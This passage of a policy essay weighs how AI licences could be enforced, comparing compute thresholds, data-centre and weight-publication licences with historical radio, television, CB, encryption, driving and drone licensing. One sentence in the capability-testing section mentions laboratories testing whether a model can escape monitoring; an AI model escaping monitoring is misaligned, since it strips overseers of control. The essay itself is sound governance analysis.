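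Users of the forum LessWrong quickly began to argue about what this meant for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for such agreements, since a dangerous model might come from a cluster too small for anyone to watch. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest, which is a correct reading of Anthropic's statement. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were about three times as efficient, so a model as good as Fable 5 would still need around 10^26. Even if his guesses are right, the same capability would need fewer than 10^25 operations in about another 15 months, based on Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

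### From training to running

Developers also improve a model after its initial training, in which it learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same score for predicting text, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149.

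Anthropic's figures count reinforcement learning as part of training, and a well-written threshold can do the same, but it can't easily count the computation used to run the model afterwards. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt on a simulated network take about 2 × 10^19 operations. Someone could make five million such attempts with the computation of a single training run of 10^26 operations, using a model that had needed no licence.

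A single training run also accounts for little of a developer's spending on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The $140 million run in the table would be about 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, other training and serving customers.

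### Thresholds that move, and other tests

A legislature could lower the threshold every year, or let a regulator do it. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. This would keep dangerous models within the rule, but it would also cover more and more small developers, most of whom would be doing nothing dangerous. A regulator would also have to choose the rate, and any error in it would compound each year.

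Another possibility is to regulate what a model can do. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that such a limit ignores reinforcement learning. Laboratories might respond by doing more of it, which Kaplan considers risky. Anthropic would test a finished model's abilities and whether it can escape monitoring, and would also measure how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access inside the laboratories.

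Such tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but they happen after training, which Smith considered too late for some risks. A compute threshold is therefore still useful as an early warning, after which regulators can use a capability test to decide what happens next. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider both.

A rule could instead apply to the developer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record all the computing time it uses and what it uses it for, and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In one example, an agreement to slow down reduces that share from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. Companies would have an incentive to label this research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could keep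 the error to about 6 per cent.

A rule based on total spending would be hard for a company like Anthropic to avoid, however efficient its training became. But it would miss a new company that spent $14 million copying what the leaders had done two years earlier, and such companies matter more as the threshold becomes less effective.

### Training runs, data centres and home devices

These proposals mostly concern training runs, which are the hardest part of the process to see from outside. A data centre's owner knows how much electricity a customer uses but may not know whether the customer is training a model or running one. A developer can also split the work between several sites. A licence for training runs therefore depends heavily on honest reporting and on a threshold that goes out of date.

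A licence for data centres is easier to enforce. Inspectors can visit the building, its owner already needed permission to connect it to the grid, and the chips came from a short list of suppliers. The licence would cover running models as well as training them. Its main weakness is that it may come to miss important smaller sites. An authority might license sites above 45 megawatts because of what they can train today, but the table implies that a site a tenth of that size could train the same models 15 months from now. The large sites would still matter, since they could train better models and run many more copies of them, but the smaller sites would need watching too.

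One gaming card can run a small model, but it would need several centuries to do 10^24 operations, so it is no threat to a licence on large training runs for now. To control what people run at home, however, a government would have to license millions of owners or make manufacturers restrict the cards.

In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that halved its own speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. The following month it accidentally published software that removed the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that completely bypassed it on most of the cards Nvidia had restricted.

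## Which features predicted whether a licence survived

Nvidia's limit on mining with its gaming cards lasted 15 months, while the American amateur radio licence is almost 114 years old. The other licences fall in between. Eight features might explain the differences, and the table scores each for the five main cases. A plus means the feature made the licence easier to enforce, a minus that it made enforcement harder, and ± that it did both. The citizens band (CB) column covers the individual licence that ended in 1983, and the encryption column covers the American export controls of the 1990s.

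| Feature | Radio receivers | Television (UK) | Amateur radio (US) | Citizens band (US) | Encryption exports (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people bound | – 11.8 million licences in Britain in 1950 | – 23.25 million licences in 2026 | + 735,304 licences | – 13.4 million licences in 1978 | + Mostly software companies |
| Visibility of a breach | – A receiver is silent | ± Aerials gave sets away, but phones have none | + Other amateurs notice a missing call sign | ± Anyone could hear users, but they had nicknames and often moved | ± Sales were public, anonymous uploads were not |
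| Chokepoint that people can't bypass | – Home builders didn't need makers or shops | ± Shops reported buyers until 2013 | – Shops sell to anyone | – Shops sold to anyone | ± American firms dominated, but books and foreign websites got round them |
| Copying or building at home | – Easy in the 1920s | + Few people built a television | – Building sets is part of the hobby | ± Possible, but ready-made sets were cheap | – One copy could supply everyone |
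| Benefit to the holder | – Programmes arrived without a licence | – Broadcasts arrive without a licence | + Frequencies, power and a call sign | – Unlicensed users had the same channels and escaped fines | ± Legal sales abroad, but of weaker products |
| Victims who complain | – Almost none | – None | + Other amateurs | ± 31,000 complaints a year, but users hid their names | – None who would know |
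| Supply from abroad | ± Foreign sets undercut the approval scheme, but their owners still needed a licence | ± Foreign streaming gives viewers a legal way to stop paying | – Imported sets are easy to buy | ± Some imported sets | – Over 800 foreign products by 1999 |
| A limit that ages | ± Some fees stayed fixed while wages rose | ± The legal definition of a receiver went out of date | + Limits in watts don't age | + Limits in watts don't age | – By 1997 a 40-bit key lasted hours |
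| Outcome | Ended between 1953 and 1974 | Survives, with 12% evasion | Survives | Ended after 25 years, leaving a licence by rule | Mostly a standing exemption since 2000 |

These scores are judgements, and a few could be reversed. For example, software companies badly wanted to sell abroad, so the benefit of an export licence might be scored as a plus.

No single feature separates the licences that survived from those that didn't. The television licence survived even though it applies to more people than the CB licence ever did, and amateur radio licensing survived without a chokepoint. Total scores don't predict survival either. If each plus counts as 1 and each minus as −1, amateur radio gets 2, television and CB both get −2, encryption gets −3 and radio receivers get −6. But Britain's radio licence lasted about twice as long as the CB licence despite its lower score, and the television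 licence still exists despite having the same score as CB.

The eight features leave out the purpose of the licence. Radio and television licences existed to raise money, and they did so despite evasion. The CB licence was supposed to make users identifiable, but it had already failed at that by the 1975 audit.

A two-part rule fits the five cases better. A licence lasts if the authority can connect an ordinary breach with a name or address, and if the remaining evasion doesn't defeat the licence's purpose. Authorities could use addresses to enforce television licences and can use call signs to identify amateurs, but CB users went by nicknames. The encryption controls worked on companies with products to sell, but not on people who copied programs. Radio receivers fit the rule less well, because inspectors could rarely detect a set from outside, but lists of addresses and the public's willingness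 to pay kept licence revenue coming in until governments found other funding.

The rule also fits the duties that remained after the CB and encryption licences shrank. Those duties fall mainly on firms that officials can identify, such as the makers of CB sets and the companies that sell encryption abroad.

### Driving licences

The driving licence has survived mass ownership, so mass ownership alone is not enough to destroy a licence. The United States had 59 million licensed drivers in 1949 and 240 million, or 87 per cent of people aged 16 and over, in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026).

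The driving licence has most of the other features that help a licence survive. People drive in public, in vehicles with number plates, and the police can ask for a licence whenever they stop a car for something else. Victims of bad driving complain. The licence is also worth having, because without it people risk a fine when they drive to work and often can't get insurance. There is no real chokepoint, though, since someone without a licence can still buy or borrow a car.

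Nobody knows how many people drive without a licence. FreightWaves' *An alarming reality* reports an analysis of a federal database that found about 4 per cent of truckers had no valid commercial licence. The share is much higher among drivers in fatal crashes, at 17 per cent (46,861 of 271,028) from 2017 to 2021, according to a law firm's count in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. That count seems to include drivers whose status was unknown, who made up almost a fifth of the Texas total. In New York City, officials linked unlicensed drivers to 284 of the 1,059 traffic deaths between 2021 and 2024, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). Crash figures probably overstate evasion, because unlicensed drivers may also drive worse.

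Losing a licence doesn't physically stop someone from driving. In June 2024, 4 per cent of drivers in Washington State had a suspended, revoked or cancelled licence. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2026) counts 808 deaths in the state between 2020 and 2024 in crashes that involved an unlicensed driver, and 82 per cent of the unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes had no valid liability insurance. Washington still requires drivers to have a licence. The requirement presumably keeps some dangerous people off the road, and one unlicensed driver can seldom hurt more than a few others.

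### Drone registration

Drones are a harder case, because people fly them from gardens and parks and the pilot may be out of sight. In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register if they owned a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Registration costs $5 and requires no exam, so it is a very light licence, but flying without it is illegal.

A federal appeals court struck down the requirement to register model aircraft in 2017, by which time about 760,000 hobbyists had registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. The court's chief judge, Garland (2018), explains the ruling in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a later case brought by the same hobbyist, John Taylor. An Act of 2012 had barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met certain conditions, and the registration rule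 was such a rule. Congress restored it later in 2017. The ruling was about the FAA's legal powers, so it is not evidence of whether people were registering.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) includes a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which estimated in 2020 that up to 200,000 drones were unregistered. More than 1.5 million owners had registered by then. These figures would put the evasion rate close to television's, but the first counts drones and the second counts owners. The academy also found that the FAA didn't track non-compliance and had acted against few unregistered owners. The FAA told Congress that it generally advised such owners and pursued fines in high-profile cases, such as flights near crowds.

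The register has since shrunk, from 392,000 hobbyists in 2024 to about 323,000 in 2025. The FAA thinks people may be losing interest in the hobby. Some may also have kept flying without renewing, but the agency has no direct count of active drones. Hobbyists don't have to register drones that weigh less than 0.55 pounds, and the Chinese company DJI makes several popular models just below that limit. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, found that 32 per cent of the drones it could classify were in the lightest category, around or below 0.55 pounds.

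Since March 2024 the FAA has fully enforced a second rule, Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and location. New drones usually have this built in, and owners of older ones can attach a small module. Remote ID is meant to identify drones as call signs identify radio amateurs. But in April 2025 only 50 per cent of commercial registrations and 31 per cent of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. These figures count registrations, not flights, and some of the drones may have been out of use or flown only at approved sites. ASSURE also thinks it highly likely that the register lags behind what people fly.

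Compliance appeared worse in a narrower check by Rupprecht Law, an aviation lawyer's website. Of about 7,500 registered aircraft from DJI and three other makers, 4,612 (62 per cent) appeared not to comply with Remote ID. A sample that small can't have included most of DJI's small drones.

Even a drone that broadcasts its identity through Remote ID is hard to police. Sensors pick up the signal from about 10 miles away at most, and there is no national network of them. The police agencies that GAO contacted for a 2024 review knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, according to sUAS News' *GAO* (2024).

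Many pilots break the rules while broadcasting who they are. In a follow-on study by the same group, 58 per cent of flights in mapped areas, which are mostly near airports, exceeded the local altitude limit, according to DroneXL (2026). Some pilots may have had separate permission. The sensors detect only drones with Remote ID, so all of these pilots were traceable in principle. The FAA reported only 18 fines for violations between 2023 and 2025, and it acted against eight pilots' certificates in 2025. An FAA order in early 2026 made legal action the default for serious violations, including flying without Remote ID, but Zoldi points out in *Hammer and Nails* that it added no staff.

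A limit set by the manufacturer held much better. Of the 6,037 flights for which ASSURE had altitudes, 22 per cent went above 400 feet, the usual legal ceiling. Fifty-one reached between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, the range that includes the default maximum in a DJI app, and only one went higher. Owners can find software online that removes this maximum, but hardly any owners in the sample seem to have used it. DroneXL reports that DJI makes 96 per cent of the drones that sensors detect, so DJI's decisions affect nearly everyone who flies one. That also means safety depends on a foreign company, which recently dropped the feature that kept its drones out of restricted airspace.

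Drones therefore look a lot like CB radio. Registration is still required by law, but it identifies pilots only some of the time, and the FAA rarely punishes those who ignore it. Of the Remote ID equipment on the register, 81 per cent for commercial drones and 76 per cent for recreational ones came built into the drone, so those owners complied with little effort.

### Five targets for an AI licence

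The same eight features apply to the five things an AI licence could cover. The scores for hosted models and commercial hosting assume that the licence binds the company and not its customers.

| Feature | Large training runs | Hosted models | Publication of weights | Commercial hosting of open weights | Private use on people's own devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people bound | + A few developers | + A few providers | + A few developers near the frontier | ± Many hosting and cloud companies | – Potentially millions |
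| Visibility of a breach | ± Power use is visible, its purpose isn't | + Providers advertise their models | + A release is public | ± Advertised models are visible, those on rented machines aren't | – It looks like any other computer use |
| Chokepoint that people can't bypass | ± Chips and data centres, with some smuggling | + The provider keeps the weights | ± The developer, but only before release | ± Hosts can refuse, but customers can go abroad | – None after the download |
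| Copying or building at home | ± Very expensive now, but costs fall quickly | ± Users can't copy the weights, but rivals can distil the answers | – One copy can supply everyone | – Anyone with enough chips can start a host | – Users only have to download a file |
| Benefit to the holder | ± Legal access to chips, in exchange for delay | + Paying customers | ± Users and publicity, but little direct income | + Business customers | – None |
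| Victims who complain | – None at this stage | ± Victims seldom know which model an attacker used, but the provider has records | – None until someone misuses a copy | ± As for hosted models, if the host keeps records | – Victims have no way to trace the user |
| Supply from abroad | ± China has chips, but far fewer | ± Foreign providers exist, but trail the leaders | – Most of the best open weights are Chinese | – Foreign hosts offer the same models | – Downloads cross borders |
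| A limit that ages | – A fixed compute threshold misses more each year | ± Officials can update a test, but rivals catch up | – Others soon publish models as good | ± A list of banned models needs constant updating | – Small models keep getting better |
| Prediction | Enforceable for a few years | Enforceable | Enforceable before release, within one country | Enforceable against established firms | Not enforceable |
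| Confidence | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |

A licence for hosted models scores best on these features, and the June order against Anthropic supports the prediction, since it took effect within hours. But the confidence extends only to stopping a particular product, because open-weight models soon offer much the same capability. The comparison with older licences is also imperfect, because a television or a CB set does one thing, while an order about hacking stops all the thousands of jobs a hosted model does.

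Limits on large training runs resemble the encryption controls in that they go out of date, but chips are a far better chokepoint than American software companies were. A licence for these runs should work while the ones that matter take tens of megawatts. Beyond a few years, this prediction is little better than a guess, because the analogy with older technology is weakest here. Unlike radios, AI models can help with research that reduces the compute needed to train the next model, so a compute threshold could go out of date faster than the limit on encryption keys did.

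The encryption cases are also the nearest precedent for a licence to publish weights. Licensing is easier to apply to weights than to encryption, because a single programmer wrote PGP but only a few companies can train a model near the frontier. Officials therefore know whom to license, at least in their own country. Once a model is released, the licence will do as little to control its spread as licensing did to control PGP's.

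Commercial hosts are more like the makers of CB sets or the shops that sold televisions. Established firms would probably comply, and most of their customers would then comply without noticing. This prediction is much weaker for companies that only rent out computers because, unlike a shop that knew it was selling a television, they may not know that a customer is running an AI model.

Private use of AI models scores worst, with a minus for every feature, and most resembles the crystal set. The radio licence lasted for decades despite similar problems because most people were willing to pay, but a licence against dangerous uses of AI would have to stop the people least willing to obey. The largest models don't yet fit on home computers, which gives an AI licence one temporary advantage over the radio licence.

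### One misuse and the value of delay

The older cases are a poor guide to how much evasion of an AI licence would be acceptable, because a single misuse of a powerful model could kill a great many people.

A licence can still be useful if some people evade it. Suppose that 1,000 people would use a certain model to try to cause a disaster, and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. If a licence stopped 88 per cent of these people, roughly the share of viewers who obey the television licence, the chance would fall to 11 per cent. But people who plan a disaster are much less law-abiding than television viewers. If the licence stopped only 10 per cent of them, the chance would still be 59 per cent.

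Delay can help even if the licence eventually stops nobody. If it holds everyone back for five months, and defenders use the time to halve each attacker's chance of success, the risk falls from 63 to 39 per cent. The benefit depends entirely on whether defenders can finish their work in that time. With AI, the delay would probably be much shorter than the roughly four years that the encryption controls achieved.

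### Is the pattern only hindsight?

Anyone who already knows what happened to five licences can find a rule that fits them. Five cases can be divided into survivors and failures in 32 ways, and weights on the eight features can be chosen to reproduce any of these from the scores in the first table, including the 31 that didn't happen. A perfect fit would therefore not show that the weights are right. The two-part rule is simpler, but it also came from cases with known outcomes.

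The features also overlap. Something people can copy at home rarely has a reliable chokepoint, and foreign supply usually weakens any chokepoint further, so three minuses may be one problem counted three times. The outcomes are open to argument too, since the CB licence ended but the rules on CB didn't. Driving licences and drones help a little to test the rule, because it wasn't based on them, but everyone knew beforehand that driving licences had survived.

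Only predictions made in advance can settle this, and one can already be made about drones. In April 2025 about 7 per cent of recreational registrations listed an add-on Remote ID module. The FAA still can't easily identify the owners of old drones that broadcast nothing, so its threat of legal action should have little effect on them. Built-in Remote ID should become more common as people buy new drones, but the share of registrations listing a module should stay low. If that share doubled by the end of 2027, it would show that a threat alone can change behaviour more than the rule tested here predicts.

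A better test would be a government ban on the same open-weight model for both commercial hosts and private users. The rule predicts that established hosts would drop the model within weeks. It also predicts that a year later private copies would still be easy to find, and that most prosecutions would be of people whose computers the police had searched for some other reason. Surveys and download counts could show roughly how many people still used the model at home. If private use fell as far as commercial hosting did, the rule would have failed on its strongest prediction, and its fit with the older licences would look like a product of hindsight.
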